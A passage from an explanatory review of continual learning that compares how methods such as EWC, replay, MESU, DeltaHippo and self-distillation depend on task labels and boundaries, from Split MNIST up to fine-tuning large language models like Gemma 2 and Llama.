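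A task-free learner can also use the labels trick, because the trick needs only the labels that come with the data. The trick has no effect when every batch contains all the classes, as is usual with scrambled digits that share one set of outputs. During a gradual transition, a batch may contain digits from two tasks. The network then trains the outputs for both, so it can learn to distinguish digits that would otherwise never appear together.

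Lee and colleagues' model, which adds experts as it learns, was barely more accurate on Split MNIST when given true task labels. This also suggests that a learner can often infer task identity during training.

### Knowing the task at test time

Even with the labels trick, the best method on Split MNIST scored 37 points below a network trained on all the data at once. Zeno and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the network choosing the wrong task at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues show how much this matters across a range of methods. *Bio-inspired, task-free continual learning through activity regularization* points out that all three standard scenarios supply the task boundaries during training, so boundaries can't explain the differences between the scenarios.

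Synaptic Intelligence followed the same pattern as EWC on Split MNIST. Its accuracy was 99.2 per cent in the task-incremental scenario, 66.9 per cent in the domain-incremental scenario and 21.2 per cent in the class-incremental scenario. Van de Ven and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks of ten classes each. The table gives final accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
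|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training in sequence | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay of stored images | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| All data at once | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

Some of the fall between columns occurs because choosing among 100 classes is harder than choosing among ten, so the gain over plain training is a better measure. EWC adds 15 points when the network knows the task at test time, three in the domain-incremental scenario and half a point in the class-incremental one.

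As on Split MNIST, separate networks did well when the task identity was available at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues divided the trainable part of the network into ten smaller networks, one for each task. These reached 76.8 per cent accuracy, slightly more than EWC, Synaptic Intelligence or replay. Learning without Forgetting did a little better still, which suggests that sharing one network allowed learning on some tasks to improve performance on others.

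Replay's strong class-incremental results required stored data and extra computation. The buffer held 100 images of each class, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set but less than 2 per cent of MNIST. Each training step also used as many old images as new ones, so it processed twice as many images as an EWC step, although EWC needed an extra pass over each task's data to measure the importances. Some of the other methods learned to generate old data instead of storing it, and used up to three times as many parameters.

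Replay in this comparison was also task-aware. The learner filled its buffer at the end of each task and used the number of tasks so far to balance old and new data, so old images counted for 80 per cent of the loss during the fifth task. Methods such as Dark Experience Replay can fill a buffer without task boundaries, but they then have to set this balance without counting tasks.

The generative classifier came closest to the accuracy of training on all the data at once. It trains a small model of each class and assigns a test image to the class whose model gives it the highest likelihood. It reached 46.8 per cent on class-incremental CIFAR-100, nine percentage points more than replay. Each model trains only on examples of its own class, so the method doesn't need task boundaries, though it does need class labels and a new model for every class. Like the other methods, it used image features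 from layers that were pretrained on CIFAR-10 and then frozen.

Weight-penalty methods perform much better when they are given the task identity at test time, but a learner that can compare classes directly can recover much of the lost performance without it.

### What happens when the task code is removed?

A task identity can also control which parts of a network are active. In context-dependent gating, each task switches off a different subset of units, so tasks share fewer weights. Masse and colleagues (2018), whose work Zenke and Laborieux review, found that gating alone did worse than Synaptic Intelligence on scrambled digits, but the two together did better than either alone.

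Leon tested a similar combination, but with a consolidation rule that needs no boundaries and slows changes to any weight that has recently changed a lot. Each artificial neuron has several branches. During both training and testing, a task code inhibits about half of the branches, with a different selection for each task. The network learned Split MNIST from reward alone, receiving 1 for the right digit and 0 otherwise, and it could always choose any of the ten digits.

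The table shows what happened when Leon removed parts of the method. Recirculation, the main learning rule, sends error signals back through the network's connections. The local rule, an earlier version, broadcasts one error signal to every weight. The network trained for 500 steps per task with recirculation and 1,500 with the local rule. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Learning rule | Change | Accuracy just after learning | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
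|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recirculation | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 0.9 |
| Recirculation | No task code | 89.5 | 19.5 | 87.5 |
| Local rule | None | 93.9 | 93.4 | 0.8 |
| Local rule | No task code | 93.4 | 22.3 | 88.9 |
| Local rule | No consolidation | 94.7 | 32.6 | 77.7 |
| Local rule | Only the output layer learns | 93.6 | 93.1 | 0.8 |

With consolidation but without the code, the network retained little more than its latest task. But removing the code also turned a task-incremental problem into a class-incremental one. EWC and Synaptic Intelligence did about as badly on class-incremental Split MNIST even though they were given every boundary, so the collapse isn't evidence that consolidation needs boundaries. Leon removed the code from both training and testing, so the experiment also doesn't show how much the code helps at each stage.

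The most surprising result is in the last row, where the network with the code reached 93.1 per cent even though its hidden neurons never learned anything. The code gives each task a partly different set of random features, and training only the output layer on them works almost as well as full training with recirculation, which added less than one point. For the local rule, consolidation seems to have helped mainly by preventing training from disrupting features that already worked.

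The code didn't help every learner. When Leon trained the same network by ordinary gradient descent with Adam, final accuracy was 19.8 per cent even with the code. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rule, because the gradient-trained network had no consolidation and also learned its neurons' thresholds. Adam may have lowered accuracy further by enlarging the small gradients in inhibited branches, which removes much of the protection inhibition gives.

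Even with the code, the results depended on the length of each task. Training with recirculation for 1,500 steps per task instead of 500 raised forgetting from 0.9 to 12.3 per cent. The consolidation rule keeps a record of weight changes for about 5,000 steps, which is long enough to cover five tasks of 500 steps but not five of 1,500. The fading of this record doesn't fully explain the forgetting, because turning off fading in a test with weaker consolidation reduced forgetting only from 29.8 to 23.0 per cent.

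The network performed well without a code on a much easier problem, identifying species of iris from four measurements of each flower. It first learned to distinguish setosa from versicolor, then versicolor from virginica, with no setosa in the data for the second stage. Accuracy on the first pair fell only from 100 to 98 per cent, a difference of less than one flower in a test set of 30. The network could also tell all three species apart with 96.4 per cent accuracy, although setosa and virginica never appeared together in training.

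The two tasks share a species, and setosa is easy to separate from the others. Leon also encoded the measurements so that flowers of different sizes activate largely different inputs. The inputs themselves may therefore have kept the species apart, as the task code did for the digits.

### Robots that have to work out their task

In reinforcement learning, the task determines which actions earn a reward, so an agent that can't identify its task may choose the wrong actions. *Continual World* (Wołczyk and colleagues, 2021) is a standard test of continual reinforcement learning in which a simulated robot arm learns a sequence of tasks, such as hammering, closing a window and placing an object on a shelf. It includes seven existing algorithms, so researchers can compare new methods with them under the same conditions.

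Two features of the benchmark complicate such comparisons. First, its tasks were chosen to differ widely in how much they help later learning, so a method can gain by reusing old skills as well as by remembering them. Second, rewards differ in scale between tasks. A task with larger rewards can produce larger gradients, so a penalty strong enough to protect one skill may be too weak or too strong for another.

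Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (Ben-Iwhiwhu, Nath and colleagues, 2022) notes that the original benchmark used tasks with faulty reward functions, which a later release corrected. The paper uses the corrected versions, so a difference between its scores and older ones could come from the tasks instead of the methods.

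Their own method needs the task identity in both training and testing. The network keeps its random initial weights, and the agent learns a separate mask over them for each task, so learning a new mask can't overwrite an old one. According to Leon, the method retained earlier tasks better than online EWC and replay did. But it stores one mask per task, while online EWC needs only the task boundaries and keeps a fixed amount of information for each weight. The mask method therefore has more information to work with and, over a long enough sequence of tasks, more storage.

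An agent may be able to infer its task instead of being told it, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues' Atari agent did from the pixels. If two tasks look alike at first but reward different actions, the agent can use its recent history, rather than a single observation, to tell them apart.

*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea in an agent called 3RL. Its recurrent network carries information from one step to the next, which can help it work out the current task. It also replays experience from earlier tasks to protect old skills. Caccia and colleagues suggest that doing without task labels could be an advantage when data and computation are limited, or when there are many tasks with complex observations. One possible reason is that an agent without labels has to look for what tasks have in common.

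The simpler recurrent agent performed at least as well as one with a transformer for memory, but neither agent received task labels, so this comparison does not show what a label is worth. Comparing 3RL with EWC would not isolate the value of a label either, because 3RL also stores old experience. The fairest test would give two agents the same memory and replay, and tell only one of them which task it faces.

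## What happens when boundaries are misplaced or arbitrary?

In most experiments, a boundary comes only after the network has trained on all of a task's data. In other settings, a task may arrive in fragments, or the data may have no natural divisions. Poorly chosen boundaries can then impair learning and distort the scores researchers use to compare methods.

### The same tasks in sixteen pieces

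Bonnet and colleagues tested fragmentation on the eleven tasks, one from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100, on which MESU had outperformed EWC and Synaptic Intelligence. In further versions of the test, they cut every task into 2, 4, 8 or 16 pieces. The network trained on the first piece of each task in turn, then on the second piece of each, and so on. With 16 pieces, the total data was the same, but the number of task changes rose from 10 to 175, and each visit to a CIFAR-100 task supplied only about 31 images per class.

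EWC and Synaptic Intelligence became much less accurate when the tasks were finely interleaved. Plain training with Adam did better than when each task was presented whole, because frequent alternation resembles shuffled data. Since interleaving helped a network with no protection against forgetting, the drop in the other two methods suggests that consolidating at every task change harmed them. MESU remained accurate and beat Adam by 2 to 17 percentage points.

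Unlike the late anchor in the one-weight example, these boundaries came when the task actually changed. But learning was no longer finished by then, so EWC consolidated the weights after training on only a sixteenth of a task, then did so again at every later visit.

Repeated consolidation can be harmless. Suppose the one-weight network alternates between tasks A and B, using online EWC with no fading. It settles at 0 on its first visit to A, at 0.2 after B, at 0.11 on its second visit to A and at 0.2 again after B. It ends every round at 0.2, the best value for both tasks together, even though the importance rises by 5 per round and reaches 80 after 16 rounds. The rising importance does no harm here because the network learns everything about each task on its first visit. But a network that has seen only 31 images of each class still has much to learn, and the penalty grows stronger with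 every visit. The Fisher information is an average over examples, so one piece of a task can add as much importance as the whole task.

The strength of the penalty may therefore explain part of the decline. Bonnet and colleagues tuned both penalties on the version with whole tasks, and a weaker penalty might have worked better with 16 times as many consolidations. A more selective rule for when to consolidate might also have helped. The Atari agent of Kirkpatrick and colleagues also returned to its games repeatedly, but it protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice.

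MESU applies the same update to every batch, whether or not the task has changed. Interleaving also makes the length of its memory window easier to choose, because the length mattered less than it did with whole tasks. A likely reason is that each task returns before much of its evidence has faded. If every piece received the same 60 passes as a whole task, each task returned after about 1,900 batches. With whole tasks, the network finished CIFAR-10 about 15,000 batches before the end of training.

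Every method used a separate output head for each task, as in the version with whole tasks, so the MESU network still received the task identity at all 175 changes. The test shows that MESU's rule for updating weights tolerates fragmented tasks, but it doesn't show that the whole system could learn from an unlabelled stream.

### Nine days, thirty days or forty-four

The CIFAR tasks correspond to different sets of classes, but a continuous record of network traffic has no tasks until someone divides it. *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning* describes an experiment with 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech university's internet provider. A transformer used two days of measurements from each of 100 busy addresses to predict the average duration of traffic flows over the next ten minutes.

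The researchers cut this stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. Each length is a whole number of weeks plus two days, so the starting weekday shifts by two days from one task to the next at all three lengths. The table gives the mean squared error at the end of training, multiplied by 1,000, and the forgetting, calculated from errors instead of accuracies. Negative forgetting means the final error was lower than any previous one.

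| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

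On the same underlying traffic, EWC had the highest error of the four methods with 9-day tasks (7 per cent above plain fine-tuning) and the lowest with 44-day tasks (11 per cent below). Someone who tested only the 9-day tasks would find almost no forgetting to prevent and might conclude that EWC wasn't worth using, but the 44-day results support the opposite conclusion.

Rankings within one cut are safer to interpret than errors across cuts, because the researchers divided the target values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data. A prediction that is wrong by 2 units has a squared error of 0.0016 after rescaling if the largest value is 50, but 0.0004 if it is 100. Changing the cut can therefore change the score of an identical prediction. Within one cut, all four methods share the same rescaled targets and test data.

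Rescaling alone probably doesn't explain the high errors with 44-day tasks. Longer tasks should tend to have larger maximum values, which would make the rescaled errors smaller. Each way of dividing the stream into tasks also sets aside different parts of it for testing, so a burst of unusual traffic could fall in the test data in one version and the training data in another.

The rescaling can also change the targets at a boundary where the traffic itself stays the same. If the largest value is 50 in one task and 100 in the next, a steady reading of 20 becomes a target of 0.4 before the boundary and 0.2 after it. The network standardises its inputs separately, so it would receive the same input but have to produce a different output. The arbitrary boundary therefore changes what a method has to learn, even if the method receives no boundary signal.

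The rankings are somewhat uncertain because the reported variation is between cuts, not between repeated runs. The gap of 0.06 between plain fine-tuning and Learning without Forgetting at 30 days could easily be noise. The reversal between EWC and plain fine-tuning is larger, but it would take repeated runs to show how reliable it is.

The researchers also propose a way to identify fragile cuts before training a model. They measure how much the data differs between neighbouring tasks and between more distant ones, then randomly move each boundary by up to a day and measure how much these differences change. The average change was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks. By this measure, the 44-day version is the most stable, yet it gave the highest errors and the widest gaps between methods. They didn't train models on the shifted cuts, so it is unknown whether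 moving a boundary by a day would change the ranking.

### Cutting and reordering one path

Korte and colleagues used an artificial stream in which they could control the changes exactly. One small network, the teacher, produced the correct answers while its weights moved gradually along a fixed path. A larger network, the student, learned to reproduce those answers by ordinary training with Adam. (This teacher defines the problem, whereas a teacher in distillation protects earlier knowledge.)

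The researchers took 5, 10 or 50 evenly spaced points along the path and treated each as a task. The student always received 10,000 training examples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. It made ten passes over each task's examples, so the total number of training steps was also the same. At the end, they tested the student on every task.

Dividing the path into more tasks raised the student's errors on the tasks that differed most from the final one, but it helped the student retain similar tasks, even much earlier ones. With 50 tasks, reversing their order reversed the pattern of errors along the path, and shuffling them removed any relation between a task's position on the path and how well the student retained it. The student's final error increased when the teacher's weights moved further over the whole stream.

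A further test suggests that the kind of change matters as well as its size. The student forgot more when only the teacher's output layer changed than when only its input or hidden layers did. Changing how the teacher turned its features into answers apparently caused more forgetting than changing the features themselves.

Changing the number of tasks in these experiments also changed the training data, not just the task labels. With five tasks, the student trained on five fixed versions of the teacher and none of the versions between them. With 50 tasks, it trained on 50 versions, with fewer examples of each. Its repeated passes over the data also followed the task divisions. The results therefore show that dividing gradual change into tasks can alter what a network learns. They don't show which protective method would work best, because the student used none.

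### The learner stays the same but its score changes

A task boundary can also affect the score without affecting the learner. Korte and colleagues predict that if the training rule never uses the boundaries, moving them will leave the loss and accuracy on each example unchanged but can change measures of forgetting and transfer. This follows from how researchers calculate these measures, as an invented example shows.

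Suppose a task-free learner trains on a stream with four equal quarters. Its accuracy on each quarter is 90 per cent just after learning it, falls to 70 per cent once it has learned the next, and then stays there. At the end, its accuracy is 70 per cent on each of the first three quarters and 90 per cent on the last. The table shows its scores when the experimenter divides the same stream in three different ways.

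| Division used for scoring | Average accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks of one quarter each | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Two tasks of two quarters each | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| One task of three quarters, then one of a quarter | 0.80 | 0.07 |

With two equal tasks, the learner has already forgotten some of the first quarter before its initial test on task 1. That test gives an average of 0.8 over the two quarters, so the later fall to 0.7 counts as only 0.1 of forgetting. The third division also raises the average accuracy, because the score gives the final quarter as much weight as the other three together.

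A method can train without task boundaries and still have a forgetting score that depends on tasks the experimenter chose. That choice can favour one method, as it did when the 200-task comparison scored only the tasks inside MESU's window. An experimenter could instead score each learner on the boundaries its own detector finds, but then two learners would be scored on different tests.

The content of each task matters as much as its length. Korte and colleagues cite a study by Jhajj and Lin of a knowledge graph, which stores facts as relations between things. Grouping the facts by type of relation produced about 9.8 percentage points more forgetting than grouping them at random. Two papers that report results on Split CIFAR-100 may also have used different sequences of tasks, because researchers have run it with anywhere from 2 to 50 classes per task and often assign classes to tasks at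 random for each run.

### Scoring without tasks

Online accuracy avoids task divisions by testing the learner throughout the stream. When each new example arrives, the learner predicts its label before training on it, and the score is the proportion of correct predictions so far. This measures how well the learner adapts to the stream, but a learner that retains almost nothing can still score well.

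Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, showed that a learner can have high online accuracy but perform poorly on the stream as a whole. They used a stream of landmark photographs with 10,788 classes. A "blind" classifier that ignored the images and repeated the previous label reached 50 per cent online accuracy, compared with 0.01 per cent for random guessing, because the same landmark often appeared several times in a row. The researchers then built a deliberately short-sighted learner by training only the last layer of a pretrained network on the most recent photographs. Its online accuracy was 82 per cent, but at the end of training it was only 5 per cent accurate on held-out photographs from the whole stream.

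To fix this, Hammoud and colleagues propose near-future accuracy, which tests the learner on examples a little further ahead in the stream. They choose the shortest gap at which recent labels no longer help the blind classifier, because the data might change more over a longer gap, making the test less relevant to the learner's current performance. Under this measure, several methods with high online accuracy did much worse, and methods designed to retain old information did best.

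Near-future accuracy doesn't measure retention directly. To measure retention, an experimenter can set aside test examples throughout the stream and test the network on them at regular intervals. Plotting accuracy against the age of the examples shows how quickly performance declines, without grouping the examples into tasks. The experimenter also needs each example's score from when it was recent, because a low final score could mean that the network never learned to answer it correctly. If the correct answers change over time, a low score on old examples may reflect successful adaptation instead of harmful forgetting.

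Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it records only whether the network's top answer is correct. A fall in the correct class from first place to second counts the same as a fall to hundredth. *The Gentle Collapse* (Anwar, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) proposes six measures based on the network's output probabilities, including the rank of the correct label, which can reveal gradual losses that accuracy misses. The researchers also used recent trends in the scores to choose examples for replay. With trends measured over only three passes through the data, a measure based on the correct label's rank gave a result of 41.1 per cent, compared with 34.8 per cent for accuracy.

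*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a loss of consistency in a learner's predictions when it updates on data it expected to see. The definition does not use performance on earlier tasks. Examples drawn from the learner's own predictions contain no new information, so a systematic change after training on them means the learner has lost some of what it knew.

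Suppose a learner has seen seven heads and three tails and predicts heads with probability 0.7. If it adds one more result to its count, its prediction becomes 8/11 after heads or 7/11 after tails. These average 0.7 when weighted by the learner's own probabilities, so the update is consistent. If its prediction instead moved to 0.9 after heads and 0.5 after tails, the average would be 0.78, and the update would have changed the learner's expectations without any new evidence.

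Sanati and colleagues prove that exact Bayesian updating doesn't forget in this sense. Their measure can track a network throughout training, with or without task boundaries. In a small classification experiment, it rose sharply when new classes appeared partway through training. For a classifier, the experimenter has to supply the inputs for the simulated examples, because the network predicts only their labels. A network that never updates is perfectly consistent even if it has learned nothing, so consistency doesn't guarantee useful knowledge.

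## Do these methods work on large pretrained models?

Several of these methods work on large pretrained models, at least on sequences of datasets. Researchers have preserved old abilities in language models with billions of parameters with weight penalties, restricted updates, self-distillation and layers that update at different rates. Some of the update rules need no boundary signal, but the experiments below all have boundaries, because they either train on one dataset after another or switch once from pretraining to new data.

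### What counts as the old task?

A pretrained model's released weights are an obvious anchor, but measuring how important each weight is to the old task is harder. The Fisher information is an average over inputs from the old task, which here is pretraining on a vast body of text that outsiders usually can't obtain. Later tasks also use the same basic language skills as pretraining, so weights that matter for pretraining often matter for the new task too.

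Someone therefore has to choose inputs that represent the abilities worth keeping. *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this choice explicit by defining the Fisher information over a "reference distribution". It uses this information to select training documents instead of penalising weight changes.

A narrow reference set leaves some of the model's abilities unprotected. Suppose the pretraining loss is 2u² + 2v², where weight u helps the model answer exam questions and weight v helps it write dialogue. A reference set of only exam questions gives u an importance of 4 and v an importance of 0, so the penalty does not protect the model's ability to write dialogue.

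The importances can also be wrong if the model doesn't fit the reference data. The empirical Fisher squares the gradient for the correct answer, so it includes the model's errors as well as the curvature. In the one-weight network at θ = 0, reference readings with mean 0.5 and variance ¼ give an average squared gradient of 16 × (¼ + ¼) = 8, although the curvature is still 4. Drawing the readings from the network's own predictions would give the correct value of 4. Van de Ven notes that optimisation researchers had already been warned against the empirical version, but that the warning seems not to have reached continual learning.

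The released weights, used as the anchor, can also have the same fault as the late anchor in the one-weight network. A model trained to follow instructions after pretraining may no longer be at a minimum of its pretraining loss.

### Teaching Gemma 2 more Lithuanian

A rough stand-in for the old data can still be useful. Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, applied EWC to an instruction-tuned Google model with 2 billion parameters. They used the released weights as the anchor and computed the empirical Fisher on MMLU, a collection of about 16,000 exam-style questions in 57 subjects. They then trained all the weights on Lithuanian web text with five penalty strengths, and ran a comparison with no penalty.

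Without the penalty, the model's benchmark accuracy fell sharply, and its accuracy in Lithuanian often fell below its starting level. With the penalty, the model kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved in Lithuanian on five. It also kept its ability to solve school mathematics problems when the penalty strength was above a million, although the web text contained little mathematics. At a strength of 10¹², the model barely changed.

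These strengths look enormous because each weight's importance is tiny. If the gradient for one example has length 1, its squared entries average 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ across 2 billion weights. A strength of a billion then gives an average pull of only 0.5 per unit of distance.

English MMLU was one of the seven benchmarks, so the result on it is weak evidence about abilities outside the reference set. The other six are more informative. Šliogeris and colleagues didn't compare EWC with any other method, and they acknowledge that using MMLU for the Fisher needs a theoretical justification. A run with an equal penalty on every weight would show whether the MMLU importances helped or whether keeping the whole model near its starting point was enough. The experiment had a single known boundary, between the original training and the Lithuanian text.

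### When old and new tasks need the same weights

Suresh and colleagues address the overlap between old and new skills. They use Memory Aware Synapses to measure each weight's importance to the new task, on the temporary copy that their method trains for that task. They then calculate the weight's relative importance,

past importance/(past importance + new importance).

A weight with past importance 4 and new importance 1 scores 0.8. If its new importance is 12, it scores 0.25. The method strengthens the penalty on weights that score above a cutoff and weakens it on the others, so the new task can change a weight that is important to both tasks.

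They tested this on BERT, an older language model often used for classification, and trained only its output layer, normalisation layers and adapters (small added modules). The scores below are F1 scores out of 100, which penalise both missed examples and false matches.

In the class-incremental test, the model learned 25 types of request to a home assistant, five at a time. The method scored 34.20, compared with 31.19 for the next-best method. It still lost an average of 67 points on earlier tasks, and every method scored far below joint training on all the data.

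The domain-incremental test used counselling conversations on six topics, such as smoking and exercise. The model had to decide whether each client statement favoured change, opposed it or did neither. Plain sequential training scored 45.26, the new method 50.48 and joint training 54.72, so the new method closed about half of the gap between sequential and joint training. A distillation method that also used a temporary network scored 50.02. The test used only three task orders, and standard deviations were about 4 to 7 points, so the new method's narrow leads over competitors could be due to chance.

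The comparison also included utility-based perturbed gradient descent, whose update rule needs no task boundaries. It scored 29.58 in the first test and 42.57 in the second, below plain sequential training. The relative-importance method, by contrast, retunes its penalty strength for every new task. It starts with a high penalty and lowers it until the model reaches a set share of its best score on that task.

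For text generation, the researchers then tried a simpler penalty that used only the past importance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They measured importance on Python programming problems, which represented the abilities the model should keep. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Python | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.60 | 6.07 |
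| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 18.80 | 42.00 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty, six strengths | 0.00 | 1.29 to 2.58 |

The model collapsed at every penalty strength tested, from 0.01 to 1,000. If the penalty were just too strong, the model should have stayed near its original scores, so unstable training is the more likely problem. Suresh and colleagues conclude that the next step is to find a better balance between the penalty and the ordinary loss. Their penalty strengths aren't comparable with those for Gemma, because output sensitivities and squared gradients are on different scales.

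### Protecting input directions instead of weights

A method that protects directions in a layer's input space has produced stronger results on larger models. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, so a change ΔW alters the output by ΔW x. If ΔW has no effect along the directions spanned by old inputs, the layer's output for those inputs stays the same, even if many of its weights change.

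Kim and Choi (2026), in *Hippocampal consolidation without replay in fully fine-tuned networks*, built a method called DeltaHippo on this principle. Its core works as follows:

1. When a task ends, pass its training data through the network again and record the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most.
2. Merge these directions with those from earlier tasks. Keep a running average, τ, of the energy that inputs have in each remaining direction.
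3. During the next task, remove the part of every update that lies along the stored directions. Multiply the rest by f/(f + μτ), where f is a noise threshold and μ is the total amount of earlier data divided by the amount in the latest task.

If f = 1, μ = 2 and τ = 0.1, the unprotected part of an update shrinks to 83 per cent of its size. This reduction matters because directions with too little energy to store individually contain some old knowledge.

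The core applies the restriction twice, first to the gradient and then to the step that Adam computes from it. Suppose the stored direction is (1, 1) and the gradient is (1, −1), which has no component along that direction. Adam rescales each entry separately, so if it halves the second one, the step becomes (1, −0.5), which changes the layer's output for the old input (1, 1). Removing the second restriction from the full method lowered final accuracy by 9.4 points.

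The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. On TACRED and FewRel, the model has to identify the relation between two things in a sentence, and on the other two datasets it has to identify what a customer or user wants. It was trained on each dataset as a sequence of tasks with new classes, and it didn't receive the task identity at test time.

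| Method | TACRED | FewRel | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning in sequence | 37.6 | 47.5 | 29.8 | 65.2 |
| Main network frozen after the first task | 66.9 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 93.1 |
| DeltaHippo, full version | 77.4 | 82.9 | 87.8 | 92.5 |

Freezing is a strong baseline because the pretrained model can already separate many of the classes. DeltaHippo's largest lead is on TACRED, where classes such as "city of residence" and "city of death" closely resemble each other. On smaller language models, it also beat methods that distil from an earlier model or replay examples the model generates itself. The main comparison for language models doesn't include a weight penalty such as EWC.

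A lower learning rate doesn't explain the gain. In one test, Kim and Choi let the weights of a smaller model move exactly as far as they did under DeltaHippo, but in the directions ordinary training would have taken. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed. A simple classifier newly trained on the network's internal states could still separate the old classes almost as well as before, so much of the knowledge was still present.

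The core version doesn't use class labels to decide what to protect, but it requires a signal when each task ends and access to that task's data at that point. The full version also stores average internal states for each class and uses them to detect when a new class is encroaching on an old one. Both versions are task-aware in training, though neither needs task identity at test time.

On TACRED with Llama-3.2-1B, the core reached 67.1 per cent and the full version 71.6, compared with 35.1 for plain fine-tuning. The core accounted for 32.0 of the 36.5 points gained. Class information mattered most for near-duplicate classes. After the model learned "state or province of birth", the core correctly classified none of the 41 test sentences for "state or provinces of residence", while the full version correctly classified 29 on average.

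A training step takes 1.25 to 1.33 times as long as in plain fine-tuning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the stored directions took up 11 to 12 gigabytes after eight tasks and 24 to 26 after fifteen. Kim and Choi tested the core only on sequences of tasks. Running it on a continuous stream would require a rule for deciding when to record new directions and which recent data to use.

### A model that teaches itself from examples

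A large language model can often follow a worked example in its prompt without any change to its weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use this ability to make the model its own teacher. Each step of their method, SDFT, has four parts:

1. Give the student a question and let it write an answer.
2. Give the teacher the same question together with an expert's answer, and record the probabilities it assigns to each word or word fragment as it reads the student's answer.
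3. Train the student to match these probabilities.
4. Move the teacher's weights slightly towards the student's, so that they form a moving average.

The teacher gets the new skill from the expert's answer in its prompt and still has the old skills in its weights. Ordinary fine-tuning instead trains the model to copy the expert's text, which may be very different from anything the model would write. On a tool-use task, the fine-tuned model diverged from the original model by 1.26, compared with 0.68 for the prompted teacher.

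Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in sequence. It learned each skill and kept the earlier ones when trained with SDFT, but with ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training moved to the next.

In another experiment, the model learned facts about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its original training data ended. With SDFT, it answered 89 per cent of the questions with every detail correct, compared with 80 per cent after fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9 per cent after further training on the articles themselves. On questions that depended on the new facts only indirectly, it scored 98 per cent with SDFT and 80 per cent with fine-tuning.

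SDFT relies on the model's ability to learn from its prompt, which improves with model size. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long to train.

Later results for smaller models are less favourable to SDFT. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SDFT had lower new-task accuracy than fine-tuning on all four tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, SDFT averaged 63.5 per cent, compared with 71.9 per cent for fine-tuning. These scores measure how well the models learned new tasks, so they don't contradict SDFT's advantage in retention.

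### Should the teacher move?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that the averaged teacher worked better than a frozen one, and that using the current student as the teacher was unstable. In other self-distillation experiments, a frozen teacher worked better. The rate α in these papers is the weighting given to the student's parameters each time the average is updated, which equals 1 − β.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) aimed to extend a model's existing safeguards to more languages. A frozen teacher gave the best balance between safety and general ability. Updating the teacher at a rate of 0.01 reduced general ability, and a rate of 0.05 caused both safety and general ability to collapse. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also found that a frozen teacher worked better than one updated at a rate of 0.05. It describes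 a feedback loop in which the student becomes more confident, the teacher copies that confidence, and the student then learns to be more confident still.

After 100 steps at a rate of 0.01, the original weights still make up 37 per cent of the average. At 0.05, they make up only 0.6 per cent, so the teacher is little more than a recent copy of the student.

The best choice also depends on what the teacher should contribute. The safety teacher already has the abilities the student should acquire, so updating it risks damaging them. A model that learns many skills in turn needs a teacher that has learned the earlier ones. In a related form of self-distillation, *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports that a frozen teacher gradually became outdated, while updating it at rates of 0.02 and 0.05 led to growing disagreement between teacher and student late in training. As a compromise, the paper proposes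 keeping the teacher fixed for a while and then refreshing it, instead of changing it slightly at every step.

SDFT's update doesn't need task boundaries or task identities, and a refresh can follow a fixed schedule. But Shenfeld and colleagues tested SDFT on separate datasets in sequence. The best rate could be different on a stream that returns to old skills after long, irregular gaps.

### Layers that update at different rates

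*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) builds several timescales into the model itself. In a standard language model, the feed-forward layers store much of the model's knowledge and stay fixed after training. The Google researchers replace each of these layers with a chain of blocks that keep learning. Each block collects its updates over a set number of tokens (words or word fragments) and then applies them together.

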